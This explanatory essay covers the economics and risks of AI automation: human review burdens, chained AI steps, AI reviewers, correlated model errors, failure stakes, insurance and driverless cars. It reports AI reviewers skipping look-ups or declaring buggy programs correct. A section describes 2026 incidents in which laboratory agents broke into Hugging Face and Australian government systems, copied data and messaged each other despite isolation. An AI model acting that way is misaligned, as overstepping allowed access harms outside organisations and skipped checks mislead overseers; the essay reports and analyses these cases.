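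The loss of practice may take longer to appear. Most senior lawyers and programmers who review AI work today learned to recognise bad work by doing the work themselves and having it corrected. If their successors mostly approve drafts, they may never develop the same judgement.

The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, but this awareness may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, concludes that it is hard to help people judge an AI system they know is usually right.

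### The value of a check

Suppose a person charges $50 for a task and gets it wrong 2% of the time, while a machine costs $2 and gets it wrong 5% of the time. The machine saves $48 per task but makes, on average, three more errors per hundred tasks, so it is cheaper overall only if an error costs less than $1,600 (48 ÷ 0.03).

Now suppose someone checks all the machine's work for $10 a task, and each error they catch costs $50 to repair. If the checks catch 80% of errors, repairs add $2 per task and 1% of tasks still go out wrong. The total cost per task is 14 + 0.01L, which is less than the person's cost however much an uncaught error costs. If the checks catch only 40%, the total is 13 + 0.03L, and the machine is cheaper only if an uncaught error costs less than $3,700.

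| Cost of an error | Person, unchecked | Machine, unchecked | Machine, 80% caught | Machine, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $60 | $27 | $19 | $28 |
| $2,000 | $90 | $102 | $34 | $73 |
| $10,000 | $250 | $502 | $114 | $313 |

Reviewers must catch 60% of the machine's errors to bring its error rate down to the person's 2%. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced readers gave the correct rating in fewer than half the cases where the suggestion was wrong. If reviewers did no better here, the machine's work would still contain more errors than the person's.

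The price of the check matters less, unless it is high. If a check that catches 80% of errors costs $20 instead of $10, the machine is still cheaper whatever an error costs. But if the checker has to redo the whole task for $50, the checked machine is cheaper only when an error costs more than $400, because the company would save nothing on labour and would benefit only from having fewer errors.

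The comparison also slightly favors the machine, because the person's work could be checked too. If the same checks caught 80% of the person's errors, the person's total would be 60.8 + 0.004L, which is less than the checked machine's if an error costs more than $7,800. A company might therefore keep a person on the highest-stakes tasks even if machine work with good checks is cheaper for everything else.

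Another option is to pay for a more accurate machine. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that the cost of accuracy rises steeply near perfection, so it is often cheapest to accept a less accurate machine and keep people for the remaining work. They expect this to stay true in many jobs even as AI gets cheaper. Their estimates come from computer vision, where they calculate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of the tasks it could affect.

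### Checking a chain of steps

The example treats a task as a single piece of work, but most jobs have several steps, and a company has to decide after which steps a person should check the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this choice in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI system do it and check the result, repeating until it is right. The AI system can also do several steps in a row, which the economists call an AI chain, while the worker checks only the last result.

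The worker checks a chain once per attempt, however many steps it contains. Adding a step therefore requires no extra checking but lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds. The economists give a three-step example in which the worker's effort can be read as minutes of time.

| Step | Doing it by hand | One AI attempt, including the check | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
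| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the company considers each step separately, it will have the worker do steps 1 and 2 by hand and leave step 3 to the AI system. That takes 35.4 minutes on average (25 + 6 + 4/0.9). If the AI system does all three, each attempt takes only the four minutes for step 3. An attempt succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the worker needs 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes. Giving the AI system all three steps therefore saves the company time, even though the system gets step 2 wrong 70% of the time.

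The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the cheapest plan is to use no AI at all. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both and the worker checks once. Demirer and colleagues found similar patterns in data on occupations and business processes. The steps done by AI tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step where it also does the neighbouring ones. These are correlations, and a language model inferred the order of the tasks in the occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order.

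Chaining thus moves people to the end of the work, and nobody checks the steps in between. This is safe in the model because the worker always recognises a bad result. If the worker caught only 80% of failed attempts at the three-step job and accepted the rest, about 37% of the accepted work would be wrong. If the worker instead did steps 1 and 2 by hand without error, as in the model, and checked step 3 equally well, about 2% would be wrong. Missing failures would also make the chain look more efficient. It would take 9.9 minutes, compared with 15.6 when the worker catches every failure, because the worker would stop retrying sooner.

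Long chains of steps suit jobs where the final result reveals earlier mistakes, such as writing a program that either produces the right figures or doesn't. A report based on the wrong sales data may still read well, so somebody should check the data before the AI system starts writing. An extra check also makes sense before any irreversible step.

### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

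In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

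By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He et al. attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

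| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but if the share in early 2025 was also 89%, the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

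The company found no obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out slower harm, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain or defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may not see the same gains.

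Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests needed review after AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of the gap, so AI authorship may not be the whole reason for it.

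### Machines that check machines

If people can't keep up with the checking, machines could do it. Programmers already run automatic tests on every change, and a second AI model can read a draft in seconds. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took over much of the code review. Developers reversed more changes than before, but the share of changes they reversed did not rise.

AI reviewers have done well on scientific papers too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, generated AI reviews of its submissions in less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which an agent and a human auditor agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a further check found mistakes by both.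 In another test, agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught faults in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

AI reviewers haven't yet freed people from the extra work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. Many developers also check whether the AI reviewer's comments are valid, which adds to their work.

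A second checker is most useful when it catches errors the first one misses. In the cost example, two independent checkers that each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64%, which is enough to bring the machine's error rate below the person's. If both miss the same errors, the catch rate stays at 40%. Two copies of one model may well miss the same errors, and even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

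In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted one bug in each of several short programs and asked AI models to find them. One program used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the program reviewed it five times. Each time, it raised an issue about sorting instead and declared the program correct. Across four models from three families, detection rates still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. Each experiment used only five programs, so the results show that such blind spots exist but not how common they are.

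AI reviewers can also skip the checking. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up every figure in the company's accounts. In 96% of the reviews it looked up either all nine or none. It switched between the two when the drafts' error rate was somewhere between 2% and 5%. If a reviewer looks up nothing at the lower rate, the more accurate drafts can end up with more errors than the less accurate ones, because their errors go uncorrected. Bainbridge's operators similarly stopped paying attention to a machine that had worked well for a long time.

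Formal proof avoids some of these weaknesses. A programmer, or an AI system, writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a small proof-checking program checks every step. The proof checker isn't affected by fatigue or by a language model's blind spots, but it can't check whether the specification describes what people want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof will be valid. To rule this out, the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

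That omission is easy to spot in a sorting program. Before a machine could prove that a report is clearer or that a redesign of a hospital's software is safe, somebody would have to write down what "clearer" or "safe" means. MCAS could have passed a formal proof, because it did what Boeing had specified. Tests have the same limitation, and a second model that receives the same faulty instructions will tend to approve work that follows them. A person can review a short specification much faster than a long program, but needs the same knowledge of what the work is for.

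## What a failure can cost

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much an uncaught error costs. The comparison of a $50 person with a $2 machine used the same cost for every error, but real errors range from a misspelt name to a wiped database.

### Four parts of stakes

Stakes have four parts. Severity is how badly one failure hurts the people or businesses it affects, and reach is how many of them it can affect. Reversibility is how fully and easily somebody can undo the harm. Joint failure means many machines go wrong at the same time.

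A factory robot that welds car bodies can kill a worker who steps into its path, so its failures can be severe and irreversible. But it can reach only as far as its arm extends, so the factory puts a fence around it, with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. Beyond the danger to people inside the fence, a failure can do little except ruin the car bodies that pass through before somebody stops the line.

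An agent with access to a company's email, customer records and payment account can affect everything those accounts control, though it can't crush anyone as a factory machine can. One wrong command can change every customer's record, and a mistaken message can go to every customer within seconds. The company can restore a deleted database if it kept a copy, but it can't recall a message that customers have read or data that a stranger has copied. Thousands of other companies may run agents on the same model, and its developer can change that model for all of them in one afternoon.

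Owners can lower each part of the stakes without making the machine any more accurate.

| Part of stakes | Factory robot | Agent with company accounts | Ways to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Can be fatal | Usually financial or legal | Lower power, spending limits |
| Reach | The space inside the fence | Every system its accounts can reach | Fences, narrow permissions |
| Reversibility | None for an injury | Good for files with backups, poor for leaks and payments | Backups, delays before an action takes effect |
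| Joint failure | Uncommon between plants | Possible wherever the same model runs | Staggered updates, different suppliers |

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says that ways to undo an action are especially important when no person reviews the action first. It argues that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

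### A thousand sites with the same average loss

Suppose 1,000 sites each use one machine of the same kind, and each machine fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails on a typical day. If every failure comes from one shared fault, all 1,000 machines fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
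|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures on one day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a year without failures | Practically zero | 69% |

If failures were independent, a day with ten or more failures would happen about once in 25,000 years, whereas the shared fault produces a day with 1,000 failures about every three years. Even if the shared fault causes only one in twenty failures, all the sites still fail together about once in 55 years.

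A shared fault often does more harm than separate faults, even if both cause the same number of failures in the long run, because the sites fail together. When one hospital's computers stop working, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but not if their computers have stopped too. A shared fault can also make the sites look safer than they are, since they have a 69% chance of getting through their first year without a single failure. Its one advantage is that a single repair can fix every site.

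Ordinary software can fail this way too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The company withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### When everyone uses the best algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Critics usually compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong with the algorithm.

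In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can rank candidates using its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it.

In a small example of how this can go wrong, one candidate is outstanding and two are ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

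If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. If it misses, the other firm corrects the mistake 70% of the time, which is how often its evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate above the one remaining rival. Together they hire the outstanding candidate 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7). If both firms use the algorithm, they hire that candidate only when the algorithm ranks them first or second, which happens 85% of the time.

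Neither firm has a reason to go back to its own evaluator. When both use the algorithm, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate. A firm that switched back alone would have a 40.5% chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

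Raghavan has since argued that the dangers of monoculture are smaller than critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that one algorithm need not shut the same people out of every job, because the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. They add that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one, whichever algorithms firms use. They accept that several different algorithms together hold more information than one of equal accuracy. A single algorithm that combined them could recover that advantage, but they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

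These defences seem sound for hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed and one applicant's loss is another's gain, but they don't carry over easily to other work. If 1,000 accountants use a model that misreads a tax rule, their errors don't make anyone else's return correct.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from different developers gives a company only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

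Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because question writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose, and people who fail a question often choose the same one. Some shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies across 568 forecasting questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found between 0.1 and 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026.

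Newer results also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select its answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models it compared got the same 6 of 46 difficult questions wrong, though this sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

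Correlations like these make a second model a much weaker backup. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on 5.5% of them (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of this difference may not be error, because good judges would also agree to reject applicants who were unsuitable for the job.

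These studies measure whether models give the same wrong answer to the same question. The chance that 1,000 companies suffer on the same day also depends on whether they ask similar questions at the same time, or whether something such as a faulty update affects them all. The erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues found on longer tasks make a single agent harder to trust and are harder to find than consistent errors, but they could be an advantage here because they are less likely to hit every company at once.

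### Perrow's two conditions

Harm can also spread between different kinds of parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that some systems will have a major accident if they run for long enough. He called these "normal accidents", and they usually begin with several small faults that would each be harmless alone.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) restates his two conditions, complexity and tight coupling, and applies them to AI. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways nobody expected and its operators get only indirect or ambiguous signs of what is happening. It is tightly coupled when trouble in one part quickly has large effects on others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can replace one who falls ill. A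 railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in predictable ways. A nuclear plant meets both conditions.

Language models easily meet the complexity condition. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, but they expected this to change, and in many workplaces it has. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools wrote much of the code and AI reviewers commented on most of it. Researchers at Princeton University warn that when agents use one another's output, a single bad result can become a premise that every later agent accepts.

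Whether a use of AI meets both conditions depends mostly on how people set it up. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to read is complex but loosely coupled, because the clerk can stop a bad letter. An agent that changes a live database without review can meet both conditions. To loosen the coupling, Bianchi and colleagues suggest simply making the system ask for confirmation before it acts.

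Perrow's theory is hard to test because its defenders can always say that a system without a major accident hasn't run long enough to have one. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that careful training, spare capacity and open reporting of mistakes had kept some complex, tightly coupled systems very safe. AI companies could adopt these practices. Perrow's theory seems more useful for finding places where nobody has time to step in than for predicting that a disaster is inevitable.

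### Laboratory agents in other organisations' systems

In 2026, agents from leading AI laboratories entered the computer systems of real organisations during training and tests. The most serious known case was a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR had reported a similar number in August, and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. In Perrow's terms, the agents were coupled in a way their developers had not intended.

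The known damage was limited. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed the agents had accessed five customer datasets but said its other models, applications and software packages were unaffected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified from its models.

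In mid-June, another OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme, while researching public spending on medicines. It copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The statistics were totals without personal details, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effects on privacy minor, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. OpenAI agents also entered at least three other Australian government systems.

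OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare intrusion. It found it on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address that staff checked once a day. The company has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, which it said allowed it to warn New South Wales about a separate intrusion within 48 hours.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. In one of the cases disclosed in July, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

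Governments responded more forcefully in November. Australia accepted every recommendation of an urgent review and will set up a regulator that can impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, though Infobae notes that the announcement did not define when a model counts as out of control. The government will also consider making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

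California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. For 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but a court could count the violations differently. The state also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

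The full extent of the harm is not public. SGGP reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the cases, and California alleges that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about the rest (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). *Fortune* counted more than 100 such incidents across the leading laboratories, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026).

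In these cases the agents had wide reach, but the known harm was mostly mild. That may partly be luck, since they entered systems where they might have been able to do more damage. The harm was hard to undo, because nobody can be sure that copied data has been permanently deleted.

### Fast losses under fixed rules

Software without AI can also fail suddenly and on a wide scale. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. The eighth still held an old, unused function, and a setting meant for the new software activated that function. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market.

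Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This caused the old function to run on all eight servers instead of one.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, several trading programs together caused trouble. According to American regulators, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a nervous market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs began rapidly trading the contracts with one another, and the increased volume made the selling program sell faster.

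At its lowest, the Dow Jones share index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%, but it recovered most of its sudden fall within half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which reversed some of the harm. Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program was to blame.

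Both cases suggest that open-ended tasks don't necessarily have higher stakes. The programs followed fixed rules and did more financial damage in minutes than the 2026 intrusions are known to have done. The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX killed people while following fixed procedures. Speed, access and coupling seem to affect the stakes more than how open-ended a task is.

Open-ended tasks make harm harder to limit beforehand. Knight's system could only trade shares, so a cap on the total value of its orders would have limited the loss, whatever the fault. Regulators fined the firm $12 million partly because it lacked adequate controls of this kind. The owner of an agent that can send messages, change records and run programs needs a separate limit for each kind of action.

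### Many cheap errors and a few expensive ones

Most AI errors do little harm. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about refunds, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Fowler's unwanted eggs cost $31.43. A client who receives an empty file from an agent can reject it and lose only time. A writer who asks for ten slogans and dislikes nine loses almost nothing.

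Estimating the cost of errors from typical ones can still give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,010 per error. A company that examined 500 errors would have a 61% chance of seeing no $1 million error, and it would then estimate the average at $10, about a hundredth of the true figure.

Companies can use this difference by letting AI systems make mistakes where errors do little harm and restricting them where one error could be ruinous. A person who approves each result before it takes effect can keep many serious errors from doing much harm. The approach depends on knowing which actions are dangerous, and the research task that led to the Medicare intrusion would probably have looked safe.

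### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones argues that AI's dangers could arrive sooner than its largest benefits. Total output can be held down by a weak link, a task so essential that it limits output however well people or machines do the other tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computing. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, partly because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

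In slides from 2026, Jones of Stanford University reasons that because software makes up about 2% of the American economy, even an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The largest gains would come only once machines could do nearly all the essential tasks.

AI could do serious damage even if it can do only one kind of work well. Suppose a job has ten essential steps of one hour each. If AI makes nine of them ten times faster, the job still takes 1.9 hours, because the remaining step still takes an hour. But if someone disables just one step, nobody can finish the job. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such a system might arrive long before machines can do most other work.

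However, attackers have weak links too. Someone who steals the design of a virus still needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and a thief who breaks into a bank's computers still has to move the money without getting caught. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and keep backup suppliers and manual procedures for essential services. Jones claims only that weak links *may* speed up the risks, and this caution seems justified. His argument is strongest for harm that someone can do with software alone, and for services that have no substitute.

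His example involves deliberate misuse, but accidents can also break an essential link. CrowdStrike's update stopped many of the company's customers from doing their work that day, even though it contributed nothing to most of that work.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to price both the average loss and the largest loss possible in a day. Suppose each failure at the 1,000 sites costs $10,000. An insurer covering all of them will pay about $3.65 million a year on average, whether the failures are independent or shared. If the failures are independent, the total barely changes from year to year, and $4.2 million would be enough in nearly every year. If one shared fault causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years but at least $10 million in about three years out of ten. It then has to keep much more money in reserve than it would for independent failures, and charge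 for doing so.

This helps explain why insurers have been wary. In late 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators to let them offer policies that exclude some AI losses, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

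Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy for losses caused by poorly performing AI tools, with backing from underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla first assesses how well a model works, and the policy can pay out if the model later does much worse. It might, for example, cover losses from a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

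This kind of policy suits a narrow task whose results people can score. It is harder to write for an agent with access to a whole company's systems, because the insurer would have to estimate how often the agent fails, what it could damage, and how many other customers would make a claim on the same day.

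## Driverless cars as a test of the comparison

Driving is an open-ended task whose failures people can count. Insurers have priced its risks for more than a century, and American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Forecasters have also been predicting driverless cars for long enough that we can check their predictions.

### Two decades of forecasts

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, Autor's co-authors on the 2003 paper, described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to make sense of approaching cars, traffic lights, billboards and perhaps a police officer. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce this behaviour. In March 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles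 through the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered about seven miles.

Driverless cars then improved quickly. Five vehicles finished a similar desert course in 2005, and six finished a course in mock city traffic in 2007. Google started its own project in 2009.

Autor thought Google's test cars were less adaptable than human drivers, although by 2014 they looked equally so. The car compared its sensor readings with maps on which engineers had marked every road, signal and sign by hand. It could brake or turn to avoid a pedestrian. But if the road differed from the map, because of a detour or a police officer standing in for a traffic light, the car signalled for its human operator to take over. Autor called the car "a train running on invisible tracks". Google had achieved environmental control by describing the surroundings to the car in advance, without rebuilding the road.

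Companies were much more optimistic.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
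| 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 vehicles and 70,000 paid trips a day in September 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

These companies were trying to attract investors and engineers, so their promises are weak evidence of what well-informed people privately expected.

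Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported service in 14 cities after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in early September. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reported 15 later that month. More than 2,100 Waymo vehicles were in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, according to Bloomberg estimates in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share that quarter was about one mile in 15,000.

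Engineers trained much of the software on examples of driving, and nobody wrote down the rules for a left turn. Levy and Murnane's observation was therefore sound, but it did not show what machines would be unable to do. The companies foresaw the technology but badly misjudged how long it would take.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the delay to the risk of learning on real roads. A chess program can learn by playing against itself for a few hours, losing as often as necessary. Each improvement to a driverless car also let it collect data in more realistic conditions, but safety concerns limited how much its developers could expand each round of driving, and the process took over two decades.

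### Maps, boundaries and remote staff

Waymo still maps an area in detail before opening it, and its cars stay within boundaries the company sets. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla, whose cars rely mainly on cameras, also confines its robotaxis to set areas. Tesla's Houston area was about as large as Waymo's whole October expansion.

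Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in late 2025 but stopped in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from the end of July. Construction makes a road differ from the map, much like the detour in Autor's example.

The person who took over Google's car in 2014 sat inside it and steered. Waymo's remote staff look at a car's camera images and answer requests for guidance. They can also suggest a path, but the company says they do not drive. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the state regulator's figures for July to September. The cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles and four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous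 quarter, so demand for remote help is growing with mileage.

The comparison with a train is therefore less accurate than it was, but it still partly applies. The cars can now handle many situations that would have required a human operator in 2014. But Waymo still chooses which streets they drive on, and people still help them in some situations.

### How automated and human drivers fail

Driverless cars don't get drunk or look at their phones. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, said of Waymo's cars, "They have never run off the road into trees" (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

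Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The table gives crashes per million miles. A ratio of 0.32 means Waymo's cars had 32% as many crashes per mile as human drivers did.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
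|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Ran into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
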